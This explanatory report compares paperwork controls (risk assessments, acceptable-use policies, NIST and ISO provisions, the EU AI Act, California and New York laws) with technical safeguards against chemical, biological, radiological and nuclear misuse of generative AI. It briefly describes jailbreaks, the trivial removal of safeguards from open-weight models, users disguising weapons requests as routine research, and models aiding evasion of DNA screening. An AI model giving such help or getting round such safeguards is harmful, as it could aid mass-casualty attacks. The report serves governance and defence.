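# Controls on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse of generative AI: documented assessment and intended-use restriction compared with technical safeguards

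## The risk and the two kinds of control

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, computer code or molecular designs in reply to a request. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. Doctors, chemists and biologists use these models for ordinary work, but they could also help someone make, obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists easier access to CBRN knowledge among the risks of generative AI.

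Organisations control this risk in two ways. They assess and document what could go wrong and state what the system is for, and they build safeguards into the system to withhold dangerous help. How well each works depends on what a model can add to an attack. Most of the public evidence on that concerns biology. Evaluators have paid chemistry less attention, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international panel of experts, and radiological and nuclear weapons hardly appear in the published tests.

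### From information to an attack

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the US think tank RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker still has to obtain the materials, then design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Each stage has technical and operational barriers, and the attacker has to stay motivated throughout. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, quantifies a similar pathway using a model with six parameters. These cover how many people have the resources and the intent, the odds of technical and operational success, the chance of an epidemic and the likely deaths.

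Since every stage has to succeed, help with a stage that was already easy changes little, but help with the hardest one can change a great deal. So the dispute is mostly about which stage is hardest. Specialists in The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* named Aum Shinrikyo as the precedent. The cult released the nerve gas sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Such groups have had less success with biological weapons. CNAS (2024), a security think tank in Washington, reported that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic sects had attempted biological attacks with limited success, and attributed this to the complexity of the work.

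Many experts think that complexity still protects us because a novice needs equipment, regulated materials and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people normally learn only at the bench. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this is too optimistic. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. This is a single case and involves an explosive rather than a virus, but it shows that a determined person can sometimes get past a barrier that experts expect to hold. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and RAND reviewed the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial in which models had failed to give novices much of an advantage. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models had often given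 wrong advice. If bad advice was part of what held the novices back, that part of the barrier shrinks as models improve.

A model's help can extend beyond providing information. In RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra distinguishes between help with acquiring a weapon, getting round the controls on materials, and designing an agent that does not occur in nature. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* lists evading the systems that screen orders for hazardous DNA among the tasks at which models are becoming more useful.

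Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with ordinary resources such as web search. Nobody can measure uplift for a whole attack because, as Guerra told the Financial Times, no one can test a person actually building a bioweapon. Researchers can test particular kinds of help instead.

### Recall, troubleshooting and design

The most basic kind is recall, in which a model repeats facts that are already in textbooks and on websites. This lets a novice find the relevant material sooner and have it explained in context. Withholding any one of these facts achieves little, since they can find it with a search engine.

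Help with troubleshooting is harder to get elsewhere. The model works out why a procedure the user tried has failed. To test this skill separately from recall, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about a realistic mistake and the failed result. Twelve independent experts answered the questions, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for questions it refused, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which the company reports the model's tests and safeguards. The test used short written answers, so it does not show whether a beginner could act on the advice.

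Design help means proposing something new, such as a protein that no one has made. How well models do this depends heavily on the task. OpenAI tests them on harmless stand-ins for dangerous design work. In one test, the model predicts which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will assemble properly. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, above the 0.288 of a simple baseline but below OpenAI's threshold for concern of 0.600. Astra also fell below the thresholds on three newer tests built on unpublished data, though OpenAI set all four thresholds provisionally, using expert judgement. In drug design, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company's Claude Mythos 5.1 worked with open-source design tools to propose proteins meant to attach to 12 drug targets. Nearly half of the proteins did so in outside laboratories, compared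 with a typical rate of 10–15%.

That last result is good news for medicine, but it is also why the boundary is hard to draw. Much of biology and chemistry is *dual use*, meaning that the same knowledge and tools serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on the toxic components of snake venom. A question about either could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm. The people most worth stopping know this and present dangerous work as ordinary research, so a control that examines only the text of a request cannot reliably determine its purpose.

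### Paper and software

An *organisational control* relies on people following rules and keeping records. The main one is the *documented assessment*, a written record by the organisation responsible for an AI system of the system's foreseeable harmful uses, their likelihood and the planned response. The organisation usually also sets an *intended-use restriction*, a rule in a policy, contract, licence or product description that people may use the system only for stated purposes. A company can produce both the assessment and the restriction without changing the model.

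A *technical safeguard* is built into the model or the service and limits what a user can obtain, whatever the user has promised. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline harmful requests or to answer them only in safe, general terms. A *classifier* is a separate model or probe that checks requests and answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. *Training-data filtering* removes hazardous documents before training, so that the model never learns their content. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to withhold, and a *universal* jailbreak works across many questions.

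*Managed access*, which companies often call trusted access, combines both kinds of control. A provider gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity, institution and purpose it has checked. People check these details using documents, and software then allows or blocks access to the capabilities.

The industry's own classification of measures against biological misuse emphasises technical safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, which the leading developers set up, published it in 2025 as the *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* lists the taxonomy's categories as capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control and wider ecosystem safeguards. It has no separate category for written assessments or usage policies.

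### One request, from assessment to review

Suppose a software company sells an AI laboratory assistant to vaccine makers. The assistant runs on a *hosted* model, which stays on its developer's computers and answers over the internet. The developer is the *provider* and the software company is the *deployer*. A user asks the assistant why a virus culture keeps failing. The exact same question could come from a technician at a vaccine maker or from someone who wants the virus for an attack and has lied about it.

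The provider made its first decision about this question months earlier, before it released the model. Its staff and outside specialists tested what the model could do and documented their conclusions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used expert red-teaming (specialists deliberately trying to draw out harmful help), automated tests and an exercise that paired PhD-level biologists with AI experts. It judged the model stronger than its predecessor but short of the next risk tier in its own policy, so it kept the predecessor's safeguards. Anthropic recorded that another model, Claude Opus 5, had capabilities in the tier that covers making known kinds of weapon. The provider also publishes a policy that forbids such use. Neither the assessment nor the policy stops a user who lies, but the assessment determines how strict the later barriers will be.

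The deployer also declares a purpose for the assistant, for example through a sign-up contract that limits it to vaccine research. An honest technician complies without noticing the limit, and a customer who lies about their work appears to comply. The clause gives the deployer grounds to close an account later, but it doesn't change the assistant's answers unless an engineer turns it into a setting.

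Account checks range from a formality to a real obstacle. OpenAI's application form for GPT‑Rosalind, its model for life scientists, is an example of a demanding check. The form, *Request access*, requires an applicant's organisation to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, name someone accountable for safety, guard against misuse by insiders and admit only individuals with an approved need. Applicants certify that their answers are true and then go through a government ID check, and OpenAI's staff review the submission. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the model left its preview in September 2026 and is now open worldwide to eligible organisations, still through trusted access. A dishonest applicant with no laboratory behind them will probably fail these checks, but one who works in a laboratory and lies only about their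 purpose may well pass, because their name, employer and job are genuine.

When the question arrives, an input classifier sorts it within moments, without taking the contract into account. For ordinary users of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. If the vaccine assistant ran on Fable, the classifiers would divert both the liar's and the technician's questions. Anthropic accepted this drawback deliberately when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, including a *safety margin* of questions that were very likely harmless. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules it uses to train the classifier, and biology-related diversions fell by about 85% in its tests. Most of the reduction was in health and teaching questions, and professional virology is still blocked.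 Vetted scientists can get past this block legitimately. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms, as its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains, and the form for vetted users has looser safeguards. The account check therefore determines which classifier screens the question.

If the question gets through, the trained model is the next obstacle. OpenAI tests this layer separately, with its classifiers switched off. It has also trained Astra to be more cautious, across more dual-use topics, with users it has flagged as potentially high risk, so a suspicious history can change the answer to an innocent-looking question. A blunt request for a weapon will normally fail at this layer. But the liar has sent the same question as the technician, and without such a flag the model cannot tell them apart. If the provider had filtered the relevant documents out of the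 training data, the model would have less to give either of them.

An output classifier then checks the answer as the model produces it. It can catch a reply that goes further than the question did, and because it ignores the user's explanation for asking, a false explanation does not help the user get past it. But it will not block an answer that is dangerous only if the user intends harm.

In the last stage, review, monitoring software and human investigators go over stored conversations hours or weeks later. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company by default keeps data from these models for 30 days for this purpose. Under a newer arrangement, business customers keep the records themselves and by default do any human review, which makes part of the process an organisational control again. Review can catch misuse that checks on single messages miss, especially when an AI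 agent takes a long series of steps that are each harmless on their own. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases found through review in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. By the time of review the user already has some answers, but closing the account can prevent further ones.

Most of this route is unavailable if the vaccine assistant runs on an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's control. The provider then has no accounts to check or conversations to review, and users can remove the classifiers and the refusal training. RAND researchers found that removing the safeguards from several such models was trivial and cheap. Only the choices the provider made before release remain, including what it left out of the training data.

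On a hosted service, the identity check and the software are the obstacles to someone who lies about their purpose. But the classifiers and the model can only guess at the purpose that users declare in the contract and the application form. Guerra adds that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but will not, on their own, slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. This leaves the question of what each kind of control achieves that the other does not.

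## What NIST and ISO documents ask organisations to do

Organisations that have to assess an AI system and declare its purpose can usually draw on existing guidance and standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes free, voluntary guidance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly sell standards, and outside auditors can certify a company's compliance with some of them. These documents cover many kinds of AI risk, so the only way to find out which measures apply to weapons is to read the individual provisions.

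### NIST's 31 actions on CBRN

The main NIST text is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. The profile describes 12 risks and suggests 212 actions against them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for the profile. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the profile remains in use as voluntary guidance.

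NIST sorts the actions under four functions. *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities, *Map* covers the system's context and what could go wrong, *Measure* covers testing, and *Manage* covers what the organisation does about the results. Each action has a code, such as GV-1.4-002 under Govern, and one or more tags naming the risks it addresses, including "CBRN Information or Capabilities". The public draft called this category just "CBRN Information" (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, 2024). The longer name also covers help with design, which matters for tools that propose new molecules.

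The profile describes the risk cautiously. NIST wrote about what generative AI might do "in the future" and cited research in which language models gave attackers minimal help beyond a search engine. It thought specialised biological and chemical design tools might help attackers more than chatbots could, and it chose to leave out speculative risks from more advanced systems. That was a fair reading of the evidence in July 2024, but models have since become much better at troubleshooting, which search engines do poorly.

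Of the 212 actions, 31 (about 15%) have the CBRN tag. All 31 also have other tags, and only eight mention CBRN or weapons in their text. The table groups the 31 actions by what an organisation would have to do to comply.

| What the organisation does | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a policy, sets a limit, assigns a role or records a risk | 17 | Risk tiers (GV-1.3-001), release thresholds (GV-1.3-002), acceptable-use policy (GV-1.4-002), list of foreseeable illegal uses (MP-1.1-004) |
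| Tests, measures or monitors | 12 | Handling of weapons queries (MS-2.6-006), resistance to circumvention (MS-2.6-007), checks on output (MG-2.2-005) |
| Changes the model or its training data | 2 | Removal of CBRN information from training data (MG-3.1-004), retraining or withdrawal of a model that exceeds set limits (MG-3.2-009) |

The sorting takes some judgement, and another reader might move a row or two. Threat modelling, for example, could count as planning or testing. But any reasonable sorting would put at most a handful of actions in the bottom row.

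Some of the 17 paper actions could matter a great deal. An organisation that follows them writes a test plan before it develops a highly capable model and brings in national security professionals where the risk warrants it. It also protects whistleblowers and has a plan for halting development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. Declining to release a dangerous model is probably the most effective control, since people cannot jailbreak a model they cannot access. But NIST suggests only that the organisation devise a plan for halting. The organisation decides what risk is unacceptable and whether to act when the risk reaches that level.

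Two of the paper actions match the controls described in the previous section. GV-1.4-002 calls for an acceptable-use policy that addresses illegal uses, which is an intended-use restriction. MP-1.1-004 calls for a record of foreseeable illegal uses that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, which is the core of a documented assessment.

The testing actions deal more directly with the system. Under MS-2.6-006, the organisation verifies that the system "properly" handles requests that could lead to weapons creation, among other harms. NIST does not define "properly", supply test questions or set a pass mark. Under MS-2.6-007, the organisation regularly looks for ways people could get round the safety measures, and MS-2.6-002 has it assess how much CBRN information the training data contains. MG-2.2-005 calls for due diligence on the system's output, including CBRN-related content. A company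 doing these checks would find out whether it has effective refusal training, but if it has none, what it does next depends on the limits it set for itself under Govern.

Only MG-3.1-004 suggests removing hazardous material from the training data. It asks organisations only to take "reasonable measures" to review the data and remove CBRN information "where appropriate". NIST placed the action in a group about third-party resources, but many firms that use such resources, such as those renting a hosted model, did not train the model and cannot filter its training data. Whether filtering by the provider achieves much is a question for experiments. The action also recommends measures against output that reproduces training data, but its examples are plagiarised, trademarked, patented and licensed content and trade secrets, not CBRN information.

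The profile also includes the other technical safeguards, but without the CBRN tag. MG-3.2-005 suggests content filters that use rules or additional machine-learning models, which would include the classifiers discussed in the previous section. Its tags cover information integrity, bias, dangerous or violent content and obscene content, and its two examples are child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. GV-3.2-003 suggests that acceptable-use policies set out which queries a system should refuse, and its only tag concerns how people and AI systems work together. MS-2.7-008 covers checking that *fine-tuning* (further training on new data) has not damaged the safety controls, and MG-1.3-001 raises the option of releasing a model in stages.

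A compliance officer who uses the tags as NIST intended and selects the rows tagged CBRN will get 31 rows, none of which includes putting a filter on the chatbot.

Little should be read into this, because instructions for a weapon could reasonably count as dangerous content, and the filter action has that tag. NIST's discussion of dangerous content also describes jailbreaking and notes that the problem applies to CBRN information. The most likely explanation is the profile's origin. It grew out of a public working group that concentrated on governance, testing before release, the origin of digital content and the disclosure of incidents. NIST acknowledges that the suggested actions mainly reflect those four subjects, which do not include safeguards against misuse.

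NIST does not appear to have revised the profile since. On its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST says it is revising the general framework from 2023, but the only generative AI profile it lists is the one from July 2024. The newest project on the page is a profile for critical infrastructure, for which NIST released a concept note in April 2026. An organisation that adopts the generative AI profile today is therefore relying on a view of CBRN risk that is more than two years old.

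*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) deals with misuse more directly. It came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a NIST unit that has since been renamed. It describes voluntary practices for identifying, measuring and mitigating risks to public safety and national security over a model's whole life. After more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, NIST added an appendix on existing ways of evaluating models. The January 2025 text was only a second public draft, so it has less standing than the profile.

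### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a *management system standard*. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work on AI, as ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. It applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI systems. Adopting it is voluntary, but an organisation that wants a certificate has to meet every requirement in the main clauses.

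Clause 6.1.4 requires the organisation to define a process for assessing how its AI systems could harm individuals, groups and societies. The assessment must cover each system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse, and the organisation must document the result. A company whose chatbot could help someone poison people must therefore assess that misuse even if its terms of service forbid it. Clause 8.4 requires the organisation to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever it makes or proposes a significant change.

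The organisation then uses the result in a separate risk assessment, in which it estimates likelihood and consequences and compares them with criteria it has set itself. It decides whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept each risk. It then chooses the *controls*, the specific measures that carry out this treatment, and checks them against a reference list in Annex A of the standard to make sure it has not overlooked anything.

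Annex A contains 38 controls. Four of them concern impact assessment:

- A.5.2 requires a process for assessing impacts throughout the system's life.
- A.5.3 requires the organisation to document the results and keep them for a set period.
- A.5.4 covers impacts on individuals and groups.
- A.5.5 covers impacts on society, which is where an attack with a pathogen or a nerve agent would belong.

Another three controls concern use. Under A.9.2 and A.9.3, the organisation documents its processes and objectives for using AI responsibly. A.9.4 requires it to make sure that the system is used in line with its intended uses and accompanying documentation. The objective behind all three is that the organisation itself, rather than its customers, should use AI responsibly. For a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model, A.9.4 mainly means following the provider's instructions. It gives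 the company no new way to find out what an anonymous customer intends.

The organisation records its choices in a *statement of applicability*, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It can leave out an Annex A control if it has a good reason, and it can add controls from any other source. None of the 38 Annex A controls is a weapons classifier, a refusal test or an identity check on users, so an organisation adds these only if it decides it needs them.

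ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives more detailed guidance on the impact assessment. It suggests that an organisation describe the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and model, where it will run and whom it could affect. The organisation then assesses the reasonably foreseeable benefits and harms, including harms from failure or misuse, and records measures to address them. The guidance also suggests setting thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses, so that planned uses above them get closer scrutiny. Because it is guidance, auditors do not certify organisations against it. Its main value for CBRN is that it puts intended use and foreseeable misuse in one record, which makes it harder to write a reassuring statement of purpose without addressing misuse.

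Independent certification bodies, rather than ISO, issue the certificates. Their auditors usually check the documents first, then return to see whether the organisation does what the documents describe. A certificate typically lasts three years, with shorter audits in between, and covers only the parts of the organisation named in its scope. It shows that the management system meets the standard, not that a model is safe or that its refusals are reliable.

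A certificate gives a customer only indirect evidence about technical safeguards. If a company lists a filter as a necessary control, the auditors should expect evidence that it exists and works, such as test reports and logs. If the company lists no filter, the auditors have none to inspect. The statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls, is therefore more informative than the certificate, and a business customer concerned about misuse should ask to see it.

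### A laboratory-supply chatbot

A hypothetical company sells glassware, reagents and instruments. It runs a chatbot on a large developer's hosted model that searches the company's product sheets to answer questions about compatibility, storage and disposal. The company decides to follow the NIST profile and get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The table shows what it might write in each record and what would happen to the chatbot's answers as a result.

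| Record | What the company writes | Change in the chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use (ISO/IEC 42005, A.9.4) | The chatbot helps customers choose, store and dispose of products in the catalogue. | None, unless an engineer puts the sentence into the chatbot's standing instructions. It would then turn away many unrelated questions, though a persistent user might talk it round. |
| Acceptable-use policy (GV-1.4-002) | Customers may not use the chatbot for weapons or any illegal purpose. | None. Customers tick a box. |
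| Foreseeable illegal uses (MP-1.1-004) | Someone could ask for help choosing supplies for a toxic agent. | None. |
| Impact assessment (clause 6.1.4, A.5.2 to A.5.5) | Many deaths are possible. The likelihood is very low. | None. |
| Release threshold (GV-1.3-002) | The chatbot will not launch if specialists get dangerous advice out of it in an agreed test. | None if it passes. If it fails, there are no answers at all until the company fixes it. |
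| Test report (MS-2.6-006, MS-2.6-007) | The chatbot refused blunt requests but gave some unsafe advice when a request looked like a routine purchase. | None. The company now knows about the fault. |
| Data review (MG-3.1-004) | The provider trained the model. The company removed two hazardous documents from its own library. | The chatbot no longer quotes the two documents. What the model already knew stays the same. |
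| Risk treatment plan (clause 6.1.3) | The company will add a filter on questions and answers and pass flagged questions to trained staff. | The chatbot withholds some answers from the day the filter goes live. |
| Statement of applicability | The filter and the monitoring are necessary, for the reasons given. | None. |
| Monitoring procedure (MG-4.1-002) | Staff review flagged conversations every week. | None at first. Later, the company may close an account or tighten the filter. |
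| Certificate | The management system meets the standard. | None. |

The treatment plan makes the biggest difference, though the change comes from the engineer who installs the filter. The rows above it are still useful, because without the list of illegal uses, nobody would have commissioned the test, and the weakness with routine-looking purchases would have gone unnoticed. The developer of the underlying model would have struggled to find this weakness because it does not know the catalogue or what an ordinary order looks like. The company knows both, and could compare a suspicious question with the customer's past purchases.

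A competitor with the same chatbot and the same test results could set a more lenient release threshold and write in its risk treatment plan: "The model's developer already blocks weapons questions. Management accepts the remaining risk." Its chatbot would go on giving the unsafe advice. The competitor could well get the same certificate, as long as the decision is consistent with its own risk criteria and the right manager has approved it. An auditor might question the reasoning, particularly with the test report on file, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a filter for this risk.

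The competitor's argument is also weak because it relies on the developer's safeguards, while the developer's terms may make business customers responsible for how their own users behave. Each company can then treat the other as the main barrier in its assessment. Control A.10.2 in Annex A applies here because it requires an organisation to allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners, suppliers and customers. If both companies applied it seriously, they would notice that neither was checking the routine-looking purchases.

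### Comparing the documents control by control

Organisations that follow more than one document use a *crosswalk*, a table that matches the provisions of one document to those of another. NIST has published a crosswalk between its general framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It matches Map 1.1, the framework's provision on intended purposes and settings, to the standard's clause 6.1.4 and four impact-assessment controls. It matches Manage 1.1, on deciding whether a system achieves its purpose and should go ahead, to provisions that include the three controls on responsible and intended use. NIST and ISO therefore ask organisations to do much the same things on assessment and purpose.

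The crosswalk pairs two NIST measures on security and safety with sensible ISO counterparts, but none of those controls involves blocking a request. For Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, NIST lists seven ISO controls, which cover data, roles, alignment with other policies, the impact assessment process, development objectives, design documentation and objectives for responsible use. For Measure 2.6, on regular safety evaluation, it lists controls on testing, monitoring, event logs and the risk assessment. The crosswalk also covers only the general framework from 2023, so it has no entries for the 212 actions or the CBRN tag. Someone who used it to move from the NIST profile to the ISO standard would lose the only label that refers to weapons.

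The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) maps the profile itself to a general catalogue of security and privacy controls. It uses a NIST method that classifies pairs of provisions by how their meanings overlap, for instance whether one contains the other or they only intersect. This helps a company avoid doing the same work twice, but it cannot supply a safeguard that is missing from both texts.

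The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has put numbers on such comparisons. Its AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of 247 control objectives, and its analysts checked how far each of five other frameworks covers them. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, gives these results for the ISO and NIST texts:

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
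| NIST general framework and profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

The figures make ISO/IEC 42001 look far stronger because they measure how much of the Alliance's own catalogue each text covers, and a large part of that catalogue is ordinary computer security. Bregkou describes the NIST gaps as expected and by design, because the NIST texts are risk frameworks and leave infrastructure security to companion documents. The missing subjects she names are data centre security, encryption key management, business continuity and interoperability, which have little to do with whether a chatbot helps someone make a weapon.

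Her results for another framework show that a raw count of gaps can mislead. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, has 104 full gaps, nearly as many as the NIST texts, but 97 of them are subjects such as physical security and human resources that the scheme deliberately leaves to other standards. Only seven concern AI itself, and one of those is a control against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

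The ISO score should be read with similar care. Bregkou describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a source of requirements and high-level control objectives, which the matrix then turns into practical guidance. So "no gap" can mean that the ISO text covers a subject in general terms without indicating what an engineer should build. The Alliance also has an interest in the result, since it offers its own catalogue as the way to close the gaps.

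The counts support the limited conclusion that the ISO and NIST texts leave a lot of the practical detail to other documents. Someone who says "we follow NIST" has therefore told a customer little about which safeguards are running. The counts cannot show that either text is better at preventing CBRN misuse. The ranking might even reverse on that subject, since the NIST profile names CBRN weapons as a risk and has 31 actions on it, while none of the ISO controls mentions them.

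### Should a standard name the safeguard?

Management standards leave the choice of safeguard to the risk assessment by design, and for good reason. ISO/IEC 42001 has to work for a hospital that schedules appointments, a bank that scores loans and a developer of frontier models, and only the developer clearly needs a weapons classifier. Making one compulsory would waste the hospital's money and lead it to treat the standard as a formality. NIST also expects organisations to vary its suggested actions according to the type of risk, the system and their own role.

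Safeguards also change faster than standards. If the ISO committee had written a particular filtering technique into the 2023 text, companies might still be installing it to satisfy auditors long after attackers had learned to get past it. A requirement to assess the risk and choose suitable controls does not go out of date in that way and, unlike a box-ticking rule, makes a named person responsible for the choice.

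This argument is persuasive for most AI risks but less so for CBRN weapons, because it depends on the organisation being able to estimate the risk and having a reason to care about all of it. A laboratory-supply company has no record of past attacks to work from, and nearly all the harm from an attack would fall on strangers.

Common methods of scoring risk make this problem worse. Many organisations rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST profile prescribes this method, but it is compatible with both. A weapons attack that a company considers very unlikely but catastrophic scores 1 × 5 = 5. Wrong advice about storing a solvent, which happens often and does moderate damage, scores 4 × 3 = 12. A company that follows these scores will address the solvent advice first and may never get to the attack. The scale also stops at 5, so an accident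 that kills one customer can get the same severity score as an attack that kills thousands.

Even a perfect risk assessment by one company covers only that company's share of the total risk. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 companies run similar chatbots, and that each chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of giving crucial help to an attacker. Each company could reasonably accept a risk that small. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one chatbot gives such help in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%. The same calculation applies to any small, independent risk spread over many organisations. If all 10,000 chatbots run on the same model, the risks are not independent, and one weakness could expose every chatbot at once.

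NIST recognises that some risks exist across a whole ecosystem, but its suggested actions, like the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, are mostly for individual organisations to carry out on their own systems. The developer of a model that many organisations share is better placed to deal with the combined risk, and so is a government that can require safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability.

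## Laws and company frameworks that tie an assessment to safeguards

A few governments and the largest AI developers have begun to tie assessment results to what the developer must do next. They mostly use an *if-then commitment*. The developer defines in advance a *capability threshold*, the level of ability that would make a model dangerous, and the safeguards a model at that level would need. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer must put those safeguards in place or withhold the model.

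NIST had already recommended something similar in its general framework. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the framework's advice that an organisation facing catastrophic risks should safely stop developing and deploying a system until it has those risks under control. Like the rest of NIST's guidance, this advice is voluntary, whereas the newer rules leave developers less freedom.

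### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives legal meaning to a company's statement of what its system is for. Article 3 defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, technical documentation, and sales and promotional material. A firm that markets a chatbot as a tutor for synthetic chemistry therefore cannot easily rely on a narrower purpose stated in the manual. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour.

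For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the provider must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It cannot avoid this duty by declaring a foreseeable misuse unintended. The rule ties a system's declared purpose closely to safeguards, but it mostly does not apply to chatbots, because the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The EU has also postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

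The models behind chatbots come under separate rules. The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that arises from the most capable models and could seriously affect public health, safety, security or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to break its safeguards, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply whatever purpose the provider declares.

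Independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can sign to show how they meet these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed it, but Meta refused. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew up a template based on the Code, and the template's CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks.

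Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies its risks and writes scenarios for each. It then gathers evidence, including model evaluations, and compares the result with *risk tiers* it has already set. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and starts the assessment again. In its framework, the company must describe in advance, at least in outline, the safeguards required at each tier. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

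AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* presents choosing risk tiers early as a real constraint, because companies would otherwise use their discretion around the time of release. A delay also costs them most at that point. But each company still sets its own tiers, so a lenient company can set lenient ones.

Signatories to the Code give the European Commission's AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. They review the framework at least once a year after a model's release and record any failure to follow it and the reason. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signing the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

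The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of these models, so the laboratory-supply company in the previous section would have no duties under it, even if its chatbot gave the unsafe advice. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### California, New York and the White House

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and includes CBRN weapons in its definition of *catastrophic risk*. The definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed behaviours, such as giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing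 a CBRN weapon.

The definition excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from sources other than AI models. It therefore doesn't cover a model that only repeats textbook material, but it could cover one that identifies why a dangerous procedure failed.

The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. They must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds and apply safeguards, and comply with it. They must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

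SB 53 mainly turns a company's published promises into legal obligations. It does not set a threshold or prescribe a filter, so a company that promises little has little to comply with. However, Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) voluntary and says it deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so a breach of the scaling policy is not automatically a breach of California law.

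The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through CBRN weapons, regardless of the threshold the company had set for itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act drops the prohibition, closely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

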